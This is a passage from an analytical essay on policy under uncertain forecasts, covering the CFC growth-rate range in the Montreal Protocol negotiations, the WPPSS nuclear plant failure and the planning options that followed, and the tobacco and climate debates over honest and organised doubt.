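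Bickel, another British delegate, suggested using arbitrary figures, and Per Bakken of Norway objected. George Strongylis, from the European Commission, then proposed that the modellers use a range of 0 to 5% a year. The participants generally accepted this range, and countries could pick their own figures within it. German and British delegates insisted that these figures were "what if" scenarios, not projections. The workshop had settled on a *scenario range*, a span of growth rates that parties plan for without agreeing which is likely.

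### What the range covered

The table shows what Gibbs's three rates and the two ends of the agreed range imply, if production starts at 1 unit a year.

| Annual growth | Production after 5 years | Production after 65 years | Total produced over 65 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 65 |
| 1.2% | 1.06 | 2.2 | 99 |
| 2.5% | 1.13 | 5.0 | 163 |
| 3.8% | 1.20 | 11.3 | 281 |
| 5% | 1.28 | 23.8 | 480 |

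After five years, CFC production would be only about 7% higher at 2.5% annual growth than at 1.2%. Production had grown by that much in 1983 alone, and the figures omitted 15 to 20% of the world total. Five more years of data would therefore have done little to show which rate was right.

CFCs accumulate in the atmosphere, so total production matters more for ozone than production in the final year. Across the range of growth rates, total production varies by a factor of about 7, compared with 24 for final-year production.

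The range was easy to accept because it excluded so little. It left out falling production and a return to the 8.7% annual growth of the 1960s, which would have multiplied production more than 200 times in 65 years. Nearly every forecast that anyone seriously defended fell within it. The range also came without probabilities, so nobody could use it to judge whether acting was worth the cost.

Controls on CFCs could still be compared despite the dispute over growth rates, because some controls work at any rate. If every country freezes production at today's level, emissions stay down whether demand would have grown by 0% or 5%. The growth rate does change the cost. With flat demand, a freeze costs producers and customers almost nothing, but at 5% growth producers lose a great deal of business and customers lose many products. An industry that expects slow growth therefore has little basis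 for complaining that a freeze will be expensive. It can still object that it wants room to expand in case its forecast is wrong, or that governments are asking for cuts below today's level, which cost money even if demand is flat.

### Leesburg: testing the controls

The second workshop met at Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1986. The Rome workshop had refused to endorse Gibbs's three rates, but modellers used them anyway, which bore out Strobach's warning about special status. Ivar Isaksen, of the University of Oslo, ran his model with releases growing by 0, 1.2, 3.0 and 3.8% a year, and found marked ozone loss in every case except zero growth. Stephen Seidel of EPA took 2.5% as the middle case from Rome. He calculated that ozone would fall by 7% by 2050 and 14% by 2075 even if the whole world adopted a capacity limit like the European Community's.

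Other results at Leesburg confirmed that predicted ozone loss depended heavily on the growth of emissions. Guy Brasseur and Anne De Rudder, whose work the European Commission submitted, calculated a loss of 6 to 9% by 2100 if CFC emissions stayed level, and more than 30% if they grew by 3% a year without limit. They held other gases constant in both cases. The Fluorocarbon Program Panel, which presented the chemical manufacturers' paper, had results that looked reassuring, but it assumed that growth would stop. It expected no significant change in total ozone if emissions stayed level, and a loss of about 3.5% if they doubled by 2008 and then levelled off.

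Hoffman explained why early emissions would make later cuts harder. Of the CFC-11 that companies released in 1987, 84% would still be in the atmosphere in 2000 and 56% in 2030. Just to hold concentrations steady, the world would have to cut its emissions by 85%. If the atmosphere could take only a limited amount, making egg cartons with CFCs would leave less room for more valuable uses later, such as making computers.

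If CFC emissions grow while the world waits to act, it has to make deeper cuts later. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the world can safely release 40 units of CFCs over the next 50 years and now releases 1 unit a year. If it acts at once, it has to cut emissions by 20%. If it waits ten years and emissions stay level, it has 30 units left for the next 40 years and has to cut by 25%. If emissions instead grow by 5% a year during the wait, they reach 1.63 units a year and total about 13 units over the decade. The world then has to cut emissions to 0.67 units a year, a reduction of 59%.

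James Hammitt of RAND analyzed this choice more carefully, comparing immediate limits with waiting 5 to 10 years for better science. Both policies in his model led to the same total emissions, so only their costs differed. Immediate limits were cheaper if the probability that cuts would prove necessary was above about 30 to 50%. This threshold barely depended on when the science would improve, but depended somewhat on how fast demand grew. Someone who put the probability at 20% therefore had a sound economic reason to wait. But Hammitt's method leaves out any additional damage that delay might cause, and including it would lower the threshold.

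Several participants wanted limits that governments could revise. Ichiro Araki of Japan proposed freezing capacity for about five years and then holding a conference on what to do next. The Canadian delegation proposed a global emission limit with a compulsory review every three to five years. In his closing remarks, Benedick said that an interim protocol, with early revision in light of new science, deserved serious consideration. UNEP also records objections, one of which was that the scientific uncertainty made it hard to persuade people to accept measures that might damage the economy.

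### The industry changes its position

That same month, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which lobbied for American producers and users of CFCs, announced its support for a limit on growth. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, then called for worldwide limits on production. Neither supported the 80% cut within five years and complete phase-out within ten that the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, wanted. But their support for limits made it much harder for governments to cite industry opposition as a reason to do nothing.

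DuPont's position made commercial sense. Paul Halter of DuPont had said in Rome that the company had spent significant sums developing alternatives without success, and that any alternatives would probably cost three to six times as much as existing CFCs. Mills thought they would cost eight to ten times as much. Few customers would pay that while they could still buy ordinary CFCs. A limit would make CFCs scarcer and more expensive, and the chairman of the session on technology in Rome observed that companies looked harder for alternatives when CFC prices rose. An international limit would also appeal to an American company that might otherwise face stricter rules at home than its European competitors.

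At Leesburg, Benedick said that industrialists were asking governments for clearer signals. Governments had to guess how fast demand for CFCs would grow. While policy was stalled, a company deciding whether to build a plant for a substitute had to guess that too, as well as whether governments would limit CFCs.

### A treaty that governments could tighten

Negotiations resumed in Geneva in December 1986. The United States proposed cutting CFCs by 95% in the long term, but by April 1987 it had lowered this to 50%. That month UNEP brought together seven scientists in Würzburg, West Germany, to test the draft controls in several atmospheric models. UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments* (1987) shows that results varied less between models than between scenarios. Given the same emissions, five models predicted ozone losses within a factor of two. The scientists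 concluded that the choice of scenario was the largest single uncertainty in the studies.

EPA had supplied the scenarios. Their baseline, the middle rate from Rome, assumed that use would grow by an average of 2.5% a year until 2050 without controls. Most of the argument about growth now concerned developing countries, which the draft treaty would treat more leniently. In one scenario, every developed country halved its use of the main CFCs, yet world emissions of CFC-11 rose from 298 million kilograms in 1985 to 657 million in 2050 because developing countries kept increasing their use. The scientists called this growth possibly the most questionable of their assumptions. The growth also depended on how much those countries already used. EPA estimated their share of world CFC-11 use at 24%, but the scientists considered such figures uncertain and ran additional cases with shares of 25%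 and 10%.

The draft treaty would freeze production and imports at their 1986 level and later reduce them. It contained two versions of the rule for the reduction. Under the first, the reduction would happen unless two-thirds of the countries voted to stop it. Under the second, it would happen only if two-thirds voted to confirm it. With 30 countries voting, opponents would need 20 votes to prevent the reduction under the first version, but only 11 under the second. An even split would lead to a reduction under the first version but not the second. Uncertainty about growth would therefore favour whichever outcome the negotiators had made the default.

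The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, froze consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then required it to fall 20% below that level from 1993 and 50% below it from 1998. The 1998 cut, the largest step, would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for at least two-thirds of their combined consumption, decided otherwise. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years to comply.

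The Protocol also required its parties to review the controls at least every four years from 1990, based on new scientific, technical and economic information. After a review, they could tighten or loosen the limits on chemicals the Protocol already covered. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption of those chemicals could bind all of them, including those that had voted against the change. This made later changes faster, because governments did not have to negotiate and ratify a new treaty each time.

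A review clause reduces the harm of being wrong in either direction. A government that thought the cuts too weak could sign and press for more, while one that thought them excessive could hope that a review would relax them. The parties tightened them in June 1990, when 93 countries agreed to phase out CFCs. As a result, nobody found out which of the growth rates proposed in Rome would have been right.

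### Why the stall ended

The agreed range let modellers use any growth rate from 0 to 5%, so governments could compare controls without first settling the forecast. Benedick told the Leesburg workshop that building a common body of data and analysis had produced broad agreement on the risks. But he had good reason to sound optimistic before the negotiations resumed, and some participants at Leesburg still complained that the long-term projections were extremely uncertain. Modellers might have used much the same rates even without an agreement at Rome, since EPA was already using them. It is easier to show that the range kept the dispute from blocking the work than that it persuaded anyone to accept controls.

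The best-known explanation is the Antarctic ozone hole. British scientists reported in May 1985, two months after the Vienna meeting, that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. By that October it was about 45% lower there than elsewhere, according to the Los Angeles Times. Officially, the hole played no part in the negotiations. At Leesburg, NASA's Robert Watson advised participants not to let the hole influence their approach to a treaty until scientists had studied it for another year or two. UNEP (1989) cited strong evidence that the hole was caused mainly by chlorine compounds, most of them man-made, and bromine compounds, but governments had signed the Protocol by then.

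That makes it unlikely that proof about the hole ended the stall. The hole may still have influenced delegates, who could follow Watson's advice in meetings and still be alarmed. It also undermined the argument for delaying controls until the ozone layer showed signs of damage. That argument assumed that the models would predict damage early enough to act, and Rowland pointed out that none of the models in use had predicted the hole.

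Substitutes and commercial interests explain the timing of DuPont's announcement better than they explain the treaty. In May 1986 DuPont had no ready replacement for the main CFCs, and its own estimate of the cost was discouraging, but it was betting that limits would create a market. European producers had the same opportunity but were slower to support controls, so the prospect of selling substitutes cannot have been enough by itself. The companies may have acted differently partly because they expected different things from their own governments.

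Haas argues that scientists influenced those expectations. He credits an *epistemic community*, an international network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, with supplying information to governments and companies and gaining control of some of the channels through which governments made decisions. In his account, its greatest achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, whose actions then changed everyone else's options. This would explain why commercial interests changed when they did. But his evidence includes more than 35 interviews from 1988 to 1990, when the Protocol was already celebrated as a success and people who had worked for it may have overestimated their part. The network had also existed for years before the stall ended, so something else must explain why it succeeded in 1987 rather than 1985.

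American diplomacy faces the same difficulty. The United States had pressed for a spray-can ban in Vienna and failed. By 1987 it had a broader proposal, and members of Congress were also applying pressure. When Senator John Chafee asked Benedick at a hearing that May whether his bills on CFCs had helped in the negotiations, Benedick said they had, though he was unlikely to tell a senator otherwise. Haas also notes that a committee of past, present and future chairs of the environment ministers drafted the European Community's position, and that the committee could support stricter controls once Britain was no longer on it. Britain could still have blocked them in the full committee, which worked by consensus. American pressure therefore met less resistance in Europe than it had two years earlier, but the United States first proposed a 95% cut and the treaty required only 50%, which suggests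 that this pressure had clear limits.

In the two and a half years between the failure in Vienna and the agreement in Montreal, scientists discovered the ozone hole, the workshops adopted the range, DuPont changed its position and the United States changed its proposal. Because these changes came so close together, a single case can't show which of them was decisive, or whether the treaty would have been agreed without any one of them.

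## Electricity in the Pacific Northwest: the cost of acting on the high forecast

In the 1970s, public utilities in the Pacific Northwest forecast that demand for electricity would keep rising by about 5% a year, and they began building five nuclear plants without waiting to see whether the forecast was right. Demand grew much more slowly. The utilities finished only one plant, and in 1983 the Washington Public Power Supply System, the agency they had set up to build power plants, defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

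### Why the utilities expected fast growth

Past growth supported the utilities' high forecast. The region's demand had doubled roughly every ten years for a quarter of a century, or about 7% a year (Lee, *The Path Along the Ridge*, 1983). Dams on the Columbia River met this demand, and each new dam made electricity cheaper. The wholesale price charged by the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells the dams' power, fell from 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1940 to 0.5 cents in 1973, after adjusting for inflation (Northwest Power Planning Council, *1983 Northwest Conservation and Electric Power Plan*, 1983). Building too much carried little risk, because demand soon caught up.

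By the mid-1960s the region had used most of its good dam sites. In 1968 Bonneville and the utilities proposed 20 nuclear plants and two coal plants, expecting demand to grow about 6% a year. This was a defensible forecast, slower than the growth they were used to. Large plants took about a decade to plan and build, so a utility that waited for signs of a shortage would have responded years too late.

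The forecasts became harder to defend in the 1970s. A history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, as the planning council is now called, describes how the utilities produced them. A consortium, the Pacific Northwest Utilities Conference Committee (PNUCC), added up its members' forecasts. Some members hired consultants, and some guessed. Many small utilities relied on Bonneville's forecasts, which PNUCC then compiled and reported back to Bonneville, so the regional total looked more independent of Bonneville than it was. Forecasters generally assumed that the growth of the last two or three years would continue, and that customers would not use less electricity if the price rose.

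The record supports the Council's criticism of the utilities, even though the Council exists because of their failure and has little reason to be kind to them. Lee reports that PNUCC overestimated demand in every year from 1969–70, and that by the late 1970s its forecasts were regularly more than 10 percentage points too high.

### What the rival studies found

Bonneville had agreed to cover the debt on the first three nuclear plants and spread the cost among all its customers. New tax rules in 1972 prevented this arrangement for later plants, so the utilities had to bear the risk of Plants 4 and 5 themselves. They would have to pay even if the plants were never finished or the power wasn't needed.

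Seattle considered taking a 10% share in Plants 4 and 5. An environmental group sued the city, then dropped the case in return for an independent study of the city's future demand. The study, *Energy 1990*, came out in January 1976. It predicted that people would use less electricity as the price rose, and concluded that conservation could reduce the need for new plants. After contentious hearings, the city council voted in July to stay out of the two plants and adopt a conservation programme instead. *Seattle program aims to save 230 MW by 1990* reported that the programme would cut the city's electricity needs by 20%. Seattle was still preparing for growth, but it could expand or stop the conservation measures.

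That same month, 88 other utilities signed up for the two plants. Bonneville had pressed them to sign, and in June it issued a formal notice that it might not be able to meet their growing needs by the mid-1980s. Its administrator, Donald Hodel, had said a year earlier that the environmental movement was in the hands of "a small, arrogant faction". Just before the utilities signed, the engineering firm Skidmore, Owings & Merrill finished a report for Bonneville, which found that conservation could cost as little as a sixth as much as nuclear power. Bonneville held the report back until October and then attacked it as "full of holes". Waiting three months to examine the report would have been a minor delay for contracts that committed the utilities for decades.

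PNUCC later cut its forecast from 4.9% a year to 3.9%, still well above the rival estimates. GAO's *Region at the Crossroads* (1978), a report to Congress by the federal audit office, compared a utility forecast of 4.8% with a forecast of 2.7% from the Northwest Energy Policy Project, a study for the region's governors. Over ten years, demand would grow by 60% at the higher rate and 31% at the lower. With the lower rate and moderate conservation, the plants already approved would meet demand until 1995. GAO advised against rushing to build more.

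GAO also found that disputes over energy sources, finance and access to cheap hydropower had left regional planning "virtually deadlocked". In the other cases a stall mostly favoured doing nothing, but here construction continued because the utilities had already signed the contracts.

Actual growth was lower than any of these forecasts. Sales figures and forecast errors that the Northwest Power and Conservation Council published in 1983 and 2001 imply that demand grew by roughly 1.5% a year between 1981 and the mid-1990s. This estimate excludes aluminium smelters and other large industries that bought directly from Bonneville, and it counts sales after any savings from conservation.

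### What the plants cost

The table uses figures from the Council's history.

| Plant | Early estimate | Final cost or last estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.0 billion | $4.3 billion | Halted in 1982 at 65% complete, cancelled in 1994 |
| 2 | $0.465 billion | $3.2 billion | Finished in 1984 |
| 3 | $1.4 billion | $4.6 billion | Halted in 1983 at 76% complete, cancelled in 1994 |
| 4 | $1.4 billion | $3.6 billion | Cancelled in 1982 |
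| 5 | $1.3 billion | $6.2 billion | Cancelled in 1982 |

Poor forecasting explains only part of this. Faster growth in demand would have made the plants more useful, but it would not have made them cheaper. The Supply System had never managed anything on this scale, and Time magazine reported that many of its 23 board members were farmers and small businessmen. Engineers were still designing the plants while crews built them, so crews repeatedly had to stop and change finished work. To keep electricity rates down during construction, the Supply System borrowed money to pay the interest on its earlier bonds. By March 1981, 45 cents of every dollar it borrowed went to interest.

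The overruns also made the forecast less accurate. Bonneville raised its rates in four steps between December 1979 and November 1983, to more than six times their earlier level, largely to pay for the plants. Customers responded by using less electricity, as *Energy 1990* had predicted. A recession reduced demand further.

In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the legal authority to sign the contracts for Plants 4 and 5. The Supply System defaulted that August. According to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*, bondholders eventually recovered about 10 cents on the dollar. Courts upheld the contracts for the first three plants, so Bonneville's customers kept paying for Plants 1 and 3, which never produced any electricity. In November 2019 they still owed about $2.3 billion in principal and interest on those two plants, with the last payment due in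 2028.

### Planning for a range of growth rates

Congress passed the Northwest Power Act in 1980. The act led to a planning council with two members each from Idaho, Montana, Oregon and Washington, and required the council to forecast electricity demand at least 20 years ahead. Where costs and environmental effects were equal, the council had to choose conservation first, then renewable energy, and conventional coal and nuclear plants last.

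Lee, who advised the council, showed how accurate a single forecast would have to be. Demand in 1980 was about 16,600 megawatts. If it grew by 1.6% a year, it would reach about 21,100 megawatts by 1995, and at 1.9% it would pass 22,000. The difference is more than the average output of a large nuclear plant, which Lee put at 600 megawatts. An error of 0.3 percentage points in the growth rate was therefore enough to leave the region with one large plant too many or too few, and no forecaster could be that precise.

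The Northwest Power Planning Council instead used four growth forecasts, from 0.7% to 2.5% a year before new conservation programmes. The region would need 250 megawatts of additional supply over 20 years at the lowest rate and 10,700 at the highest. The range served the same purpose as the one for CFCs, but its upper limit was below the 2.7% that the Northwest Energy Policy Project had considered most likely a few years earlier. Planners who have just been badly wrong in one direction can overcorrect, and a range that is too narrow gives false confidence, although growth stayed within the range in this case.

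The Council planned to meet slow growth in demand with conservation alone. If demand grew faster, it would add hydropower, then power from industrial boilers, gas or oil turbines, and finally coal. It could expand or suspend conservation programmes quickly, but coal plants took about ten years to complete, so it proposed to buy *options* on these and other generating plants. Bonneville would pay a developer to find a site, obtain the permits and design a plant, and in return Bonneville and the Council would decide when construction began. If demand didn't appear, they could delay or abandon the plant.

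### Why a shorter lead time helps in both directions

An example with round numbers shows the benefit of a shorter lead time. Suppose demand is 16,000 megawatts today, and planners know only that it will grow by between 0.7% and 2.5% a year. They must decide now how much capacity to have at the end of the lead time.

| Lead time | Demand at 0.7% growth | Demand at 2.5% growth | Difference | Difference in 500-megawatt plants |
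|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 17,160 | 20,480 | 3,320 | 6.6 |
| 7 years | 16,800 | 19,020 | 2,220 | 4.4 |
| 5 years | 16,570 | 18,100 | 1,530 | 3.1 |
| 4 years | 16,450 | 17,660 | 1,210 | 2.4 |

With a ten-year lead time, planners who build for fast growth and get slow growth end up with six or seven plants too many, and those who make the opposite mistake end up short by the same number. With a four-year lead time, either mistake amounts to two or three plants, and planners can correct it sooner. The shorter lead time helps even if forecasts don't improve, because planners don't have to forecast as far ahead.

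Options were meant to produce this reduction. A coal plant took about ten years to complete. Finding a site, licensing and design took five or six of those years but cost as little as $48 per kilowatt. That is $24 million for a 500-megawatt plant, compared with Lee's estimate of roughly $1 billion for the full cost. Once licensed, the plant took another five and a quarter years to build. Ordering the boiler in advance raised the initial cost to $180 per kilowatt, or $90 million, and cut the remaining time to four years.

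Whether an option is worth buying depends on how likely the region is to need the plant. Suppose a shortage would cost $100 million (an invented figure) for every year the region waits for the plant. Having the licence ready saves about five years, or $500 million, so the option pays for itself if the chance of needing the plant is above about 5%. Ordering the boiler costs another $66 million and saves a further year and a quarter, or $125 million, so it makes sense only if the chance is above about 53%. The Council likewise reserved the second step for plants the region would probably need.

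Options also had drawbacks. A nuclear plant was a poor candidate, because Plant 4 would still have needed seven years of construction after the option stage. Lee cites an analysis by the research organisation Battelle, which found that developers would almost certainly have to change some of their plans after a delay of more than five years. Some options would expire unused. The Council compared payments for options to insurance premiums, and warned that insuring against very unlikely events was usually a waste of money.

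### What happened to the options

The region had surplus power in 1983, so it had little immediate use for options. The Council planned to buy them on six hydropower sites, partly to show that the idea worked. It calculated that it could wait until 1988 to buy the first option on a coal plant, or until 1986 if conservation and renewable energy fell 1,700 megawatts short. It still had legal and regulatory obstacles to resolve. The 1983 plan therefore offers a good theoretical case for options, but no evidence of how they would have performed in a boom.

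Plants 1 and 3 came to serve as options, since the region could choose whether to finish them, but by then it had already spent far more than a licence and a design would have cost. After halting construction, Bonneville paid for more than ten years to keep both plants in a condition that would allow work to resume, then gave up on them in 1994.

In its plan, the Northwest Power Planning Council (1991) was still looking for power sources that it could add quickly and in small amounts. In a later draft, the Northwest Power and Conservation Council observed that lead times had fallen so much since the early 1980s that few decisions depended on demand more than five years ahead. It attributed the drop to a move away from large coal and nuclear plants, so option contracts may have had little to do with it.

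The surplus eventually ended. In June 2001 the region had a shortage and high prices, and the Northwest Power and Conservation Council was tracking monthly demand to help manage them.

### How far the lesson applies to hazards

The utilities and the Council both took high forecasts seriously, but the utilities committed more before demand appeared. They signed contracts that they could not leave, for plants that were useless until complete, while Seattle and the Council chose measures that they could stop. The Council planned to buy options on the schedule that its highest forecast required. A legislature worried about acting too early on AI could also limit its early commitments, for example by drafting a rule and training the staff to enforce it before deciding whether to bring it into force.

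The comparison has limits, because an unneeded power plant mainly wastes money. Years of higher electricity bills were a hardship for people on low incomes, but the loss was limited to what the utilities had spent and borrowed, and customers will eventually pay off the debt. A region that builds too little can often buy power from its neighbours while it catches up. A later rule cannot quickly reverse some hazards, such as the build-up of CFCs, or help people who have already died in an accident.

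The Council's method also relied on timely warnings, which planners could expect because utilities measure demand continuously. A rule prepared in advance is much less useful against a hazard that goes unnoticed until it does serious damage.

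## Tobacco and climate change: honest uncertainty and organised doubt

A scientist who doubts a forecast and a company that pays people to doubt it can use the same words. Both ask for more research, and both can usually point to a real gap in the evidence. Tobacco is the best-documented case of organised doubt, because leaks and lawsuits eventually made the companies' internal papers public. Climate change is a more mixed case, with honest uncertainty, organised doubt and a serious economic argument for delay.

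### What the tobacco companies wrote to each other

In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States published studies showing that lung cancer patients had smoked more than other patients. In 1954 the six major American cigarette manufacturers set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. *Blowing Smoke*, by the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, describes the committee as well-paid employment for scientists willing to cast doubt on the evidence. The Center is a critic of the industry, but people inside the industry described the industry's strategy in similar terms.

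The best-known example of organised doubt is a 1969 proposal from the cigarette manufacturer Brown & Williamson, quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*. "Doubt is our product," its author wrote, because it was the best way to compete with the facts the public had already absorbed. The author proposed printing defensive text in cigarette advertisements, but also hoped that a public controversy would give the industry a chance to explain "the real facts", and so may have sincerely felt that the industry was being wronged.

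In a 1972 memo, Fred Panzer, who worked in public relations for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, explained the industry's strategy to the institute's president. He wrote that for nearly twenty years it had relied on "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", defending people's right to smoke, and encouraging research as the only way to settle the question. He called this a "holding strategy". Scientists could have refuted a flat denial, but they always have some questions left to answer, so the industry could sustain doubt without winning the scientific argument. Insisting that only research could settle the question also gave it an argument for delaying every other response.

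The tobacco industry had good reason to want delay, because a 1965 law had temporarily stopped the Federal Trade Commission from requiring health warnings in cigarette advertisements. *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought*, a collection of trade opinion from the late 1960s, looks ahead gloomily to the end of this protection in 1969. One distributor complained that smokers were starting to believe the "wild statistical claims" of the health authorities.

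Some people in the industry were much less doubtful in private. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote a memo on the upcoming report by the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health official. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats it as evidence that senior executives already knew smoking was dangerous. In the memo, Yeaman wrote that the company sold nicotine, which he called an addictive drug. According to *Nicotine and addiction* (1995), staff at Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco, studied the drug's effects from 1962 to 1984. Yet in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

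The tobacco industry paid for real research, but its lawyers helped to select the projects, as *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) describes. A lawyer who expects to defend a company in court has little reason to approve a study that might prove the other side right.

These documents are not a random sample. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) says they came from an anonymous source, Congress and the papers of a former British American Tobacco officer, and people who leak documents tend to choose damaging ones. But lawsuits later forced other companies to release millions of pages, and in 2006 a US federal judge ruled that the major manufacturers had deceived the public for decades.

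Without such documents, it is hard to judge a speaker's motives. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares recent statements about AI with a cancer doctor's testimony to Congress in 1965. The doctor said Congress should do nothing without "reasonably positive evidence", but a doctor who was honestly unconvinced could have said the same.

The industry also changed its position when its legal needs changed. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the historian Robert Proctor, who has testified against the companies, said they later argued in court that everybody had always known smoking was harmful, so the smokers suing them had only themselves to blame.

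### How long regulation took

| Measure in the United States | Year | Years after the 1950 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon General's report concludes that smoking causes lung cancer | 1964 | 14 |
| Health warnings on cigarette packets | 1966 | 16 |
| End of cigarette advertising on radio and television | 1971 | 21 |
| Food and Drug Administration gains authority over tobacco products | 2009 | 59 |

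Organised doubt explains only part of the 59 years. In the early 1950s the case against smoking was largely statistical, and some eminent statisticians suspected that a common cause, perhaps genetic, led people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Politicians would have hesitated even if the companies had kept quiet, because millions of voters smoked and tobacco supported farmers and brought in tax revenue.

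Britain ended cigarette advertising on television in 1965, more than five years before the United States. Both governments had the same science, so scientific uncertainty can't explain the gap. It is an even weaker explanation for the 45 years between the Surgeon General's report and the 2009 law. No one can measure how much of the delay the industry's campaign caused, as opposed to its lobbying and the popularity of smoking.

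### Two reports on the same warming

The climate debate of the early 1980s began with much more honest uncertainty. In 1979 a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. In 1982 a second panel found no reason to change this estimate. *Changing Climate* (1983), a US National Research Council review that Congress had requested, reprinted both panels' conclusions.

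The economists William Nordhaus and Gary Yohe built a simple model of the world economy for the Academy's report to estimate when CO₂ would double. In *Future Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Fossil Fuels*, they gave a high, a middle and a low value to each of ten uncertain quantities, such as population growth and the cost of extracting coal. They then sampled 1,000 of the 59,049 (3¹⁰) possible combinations. They also widened some of the published ranges by nearly half, because experts tend to cluster too closely around the current consensus.

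On average, CO₂ emissions grew by about 1.6% a year until 2025 and by slightly less than 1% a year after that. The table shows when CO₂ would reach 600 parts per million, roughly double its level before industrialisation.

| Year | Chance that CO₂ has doubled by then |
|---|---|
| 2035 | 5% |
| 2050 | 25% |
| 2065 | 50% |
| 2100 | 75% |

Nordhaus and Yohe noted that the paths stay close together for the first 25 to 50 years and then spread widely. Their average has held up well so far. Fossil fuel emissions have roughly doubled since the early 1980s, growing by about 1.6 or 1.7% a year.

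The EPA published its own report in the same season, in a far more urgent tone. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Greenhouse effect' poses serious problem, EPA says* reported that the agency expected the world to warm by 2°C by 2040 and 5°C by 2100, with effects beginning within a decade. The EPA report's main author, Stephen Seidel, later presented the agency's ozone calculations at Leesburg. According to Gizmodo, Reagan administration officials called the report "unnecessarily alarmist".

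The two reports drew on similar science, but the EPA gave dates for particular temperatures, while the Academy gave odds for CO₂ and a range for the eventual warming. The EPA's scenarios also included other greenhouse gases, such as methane and nitrous oxide, which make any given temperature arrive sooner. A commentator observed in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Can we delay a greenhouse warming* that scientists understood the role of these gases poorly.

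#### What each report advised

The Academy recommended research and no immediate change to the US energy programme. This advice grew out of a 1980 panel led by the economist Thomas Schelling, who later wrote the Academy's chapter on social effects. The panel told the government, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop." In the model with two forecasters, this is a claim that a useful warning will probably come and that a response will still work when it does.

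Charney's panel had given a reason to doubt this. The oceans absorb heat and could delay the warming by decades, so people might get no clear warning until substantial climate change was unavoidable. Verner Suomi concluded in the foreword to the 1979 report, as the National Research Council records, that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

The 1982 panel estimated that the atmosphere and the upper 500 metres of ocean take about 20 to 30 years to adjust. Suppose the delay is 25 years and the CO₂ already in the air commits the world to an extra 0.3°C every decade. At any given time, about 0.75°C of warming would then be on its way but not yet measurable. Even if Schelling's panel correctly predicted how fast scientists would learn, it could have been wrong that they would learn in time.

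The EPA was pessimistic about prevention. Its report *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?* tested whether limits on fossil fuels would slow the warming and whether they were economically and politically feasible. The agency calculated that even a worldwide tax of up to 300% on fossil fuels would delay 2°C of warming by only about five years. A ban on coal by 2000 would delay it by about 15 years, but the agency did not consider a ban realistic. Many readers took the answer to the title's question to be "not much", but the Oak Ridge commentator disputed that interpretation.

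The agency with the more alarming forecast did not call for immediate cuts either. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) points out that both reports rejected short-term changes to US energy policy. People who expect rapid change may still favour waiting if they think no available measure will work.

#### Was the Academy's caution honest?

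In 2008 the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued that it was not entirely honest. In their account, the committee's chairman, the physicist William Nierenberg, rewrote the summary to play down the worries of the other physical scientists and to favour the economists. Nierenberg's son Nicolas is the first author of the 2010 reply, so neither account comes from a disinterested party. (Oreskes is also a co-author of the study of Exxon below.)

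The reply is persuasive on several points. The Academy chose Nierenberg before Ronald Reagan was elected, and Congress had asked for the economic analysis. Other expert groups at the time also thought it too early to limit emissions. When one oceanographer's theory suggested that warming might be a smaller problem, Nierenberg called it speculative, according to the minutes. He later helped to found the Marshall Institute, which became known for attacking climate science, but that doesn't show what he did to the 1983 report.

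Some people in government did find the uncertainty convenient. The Carter administration wanted to produce 2 million barrels of synthetic fuel a day, much of it from coal. Its science adviser, Frank Press, objected angrily in 1980 when another White House office drafted a warning about CO₂. He called the hazards "speculative and uncertain", a description many scientists would have accepted. His office had asked the Academy for advice, but full funding for the study did not arrive until June 1981. Nierenberg was among those who lobbied for the money, which would be surprising if he were trying to keep the question open.

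### What Exxon projected and what it told the public

Exxon's scientists were studying the same problem. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collects every temperature projection that could be found in the company's available internal documents and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003. There were 16, in seven internal memos and five published papers. Company scientists had produced 12 of the projections, mostly with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research.

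The researchers compared each of the 16 projections with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. They counted a projection as accurate if the projected and observed trends differed by no more than the statistical uncertainty, and ten passed. Three of the projections came from one graph and three from another, and counting each graph or table only once gives ten out of 12. In a separate comparison that allowed for errors in the assumed amount of CO₂, 12 of the 16 passed.

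| | Exxon's projections | Independent projections |
|---|---|---|
| Average warming per decade | 0.20°C ± 0.04 | 0.19°C ± 0.03 |
| Average skill score | 67% | 69% |

A *skill score* of 100% means a perfect match, and 0% means the projection did no better than assuming no warming. That assumption is easy to beat in a warming world, so the comparison with independent scientists is more informative than the score. The earliest projection, from 1977, overestimated warming.

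Exxon's scientists may have been right in 1982 partly by luck, so their confidence at the time is better evidence of the company's honesty than the accuracy of their projections. Those projections had an average uncertainty of about 21%, compared with 16% for academic ones, and the scientists never suggested that there might be no human-caused warming.

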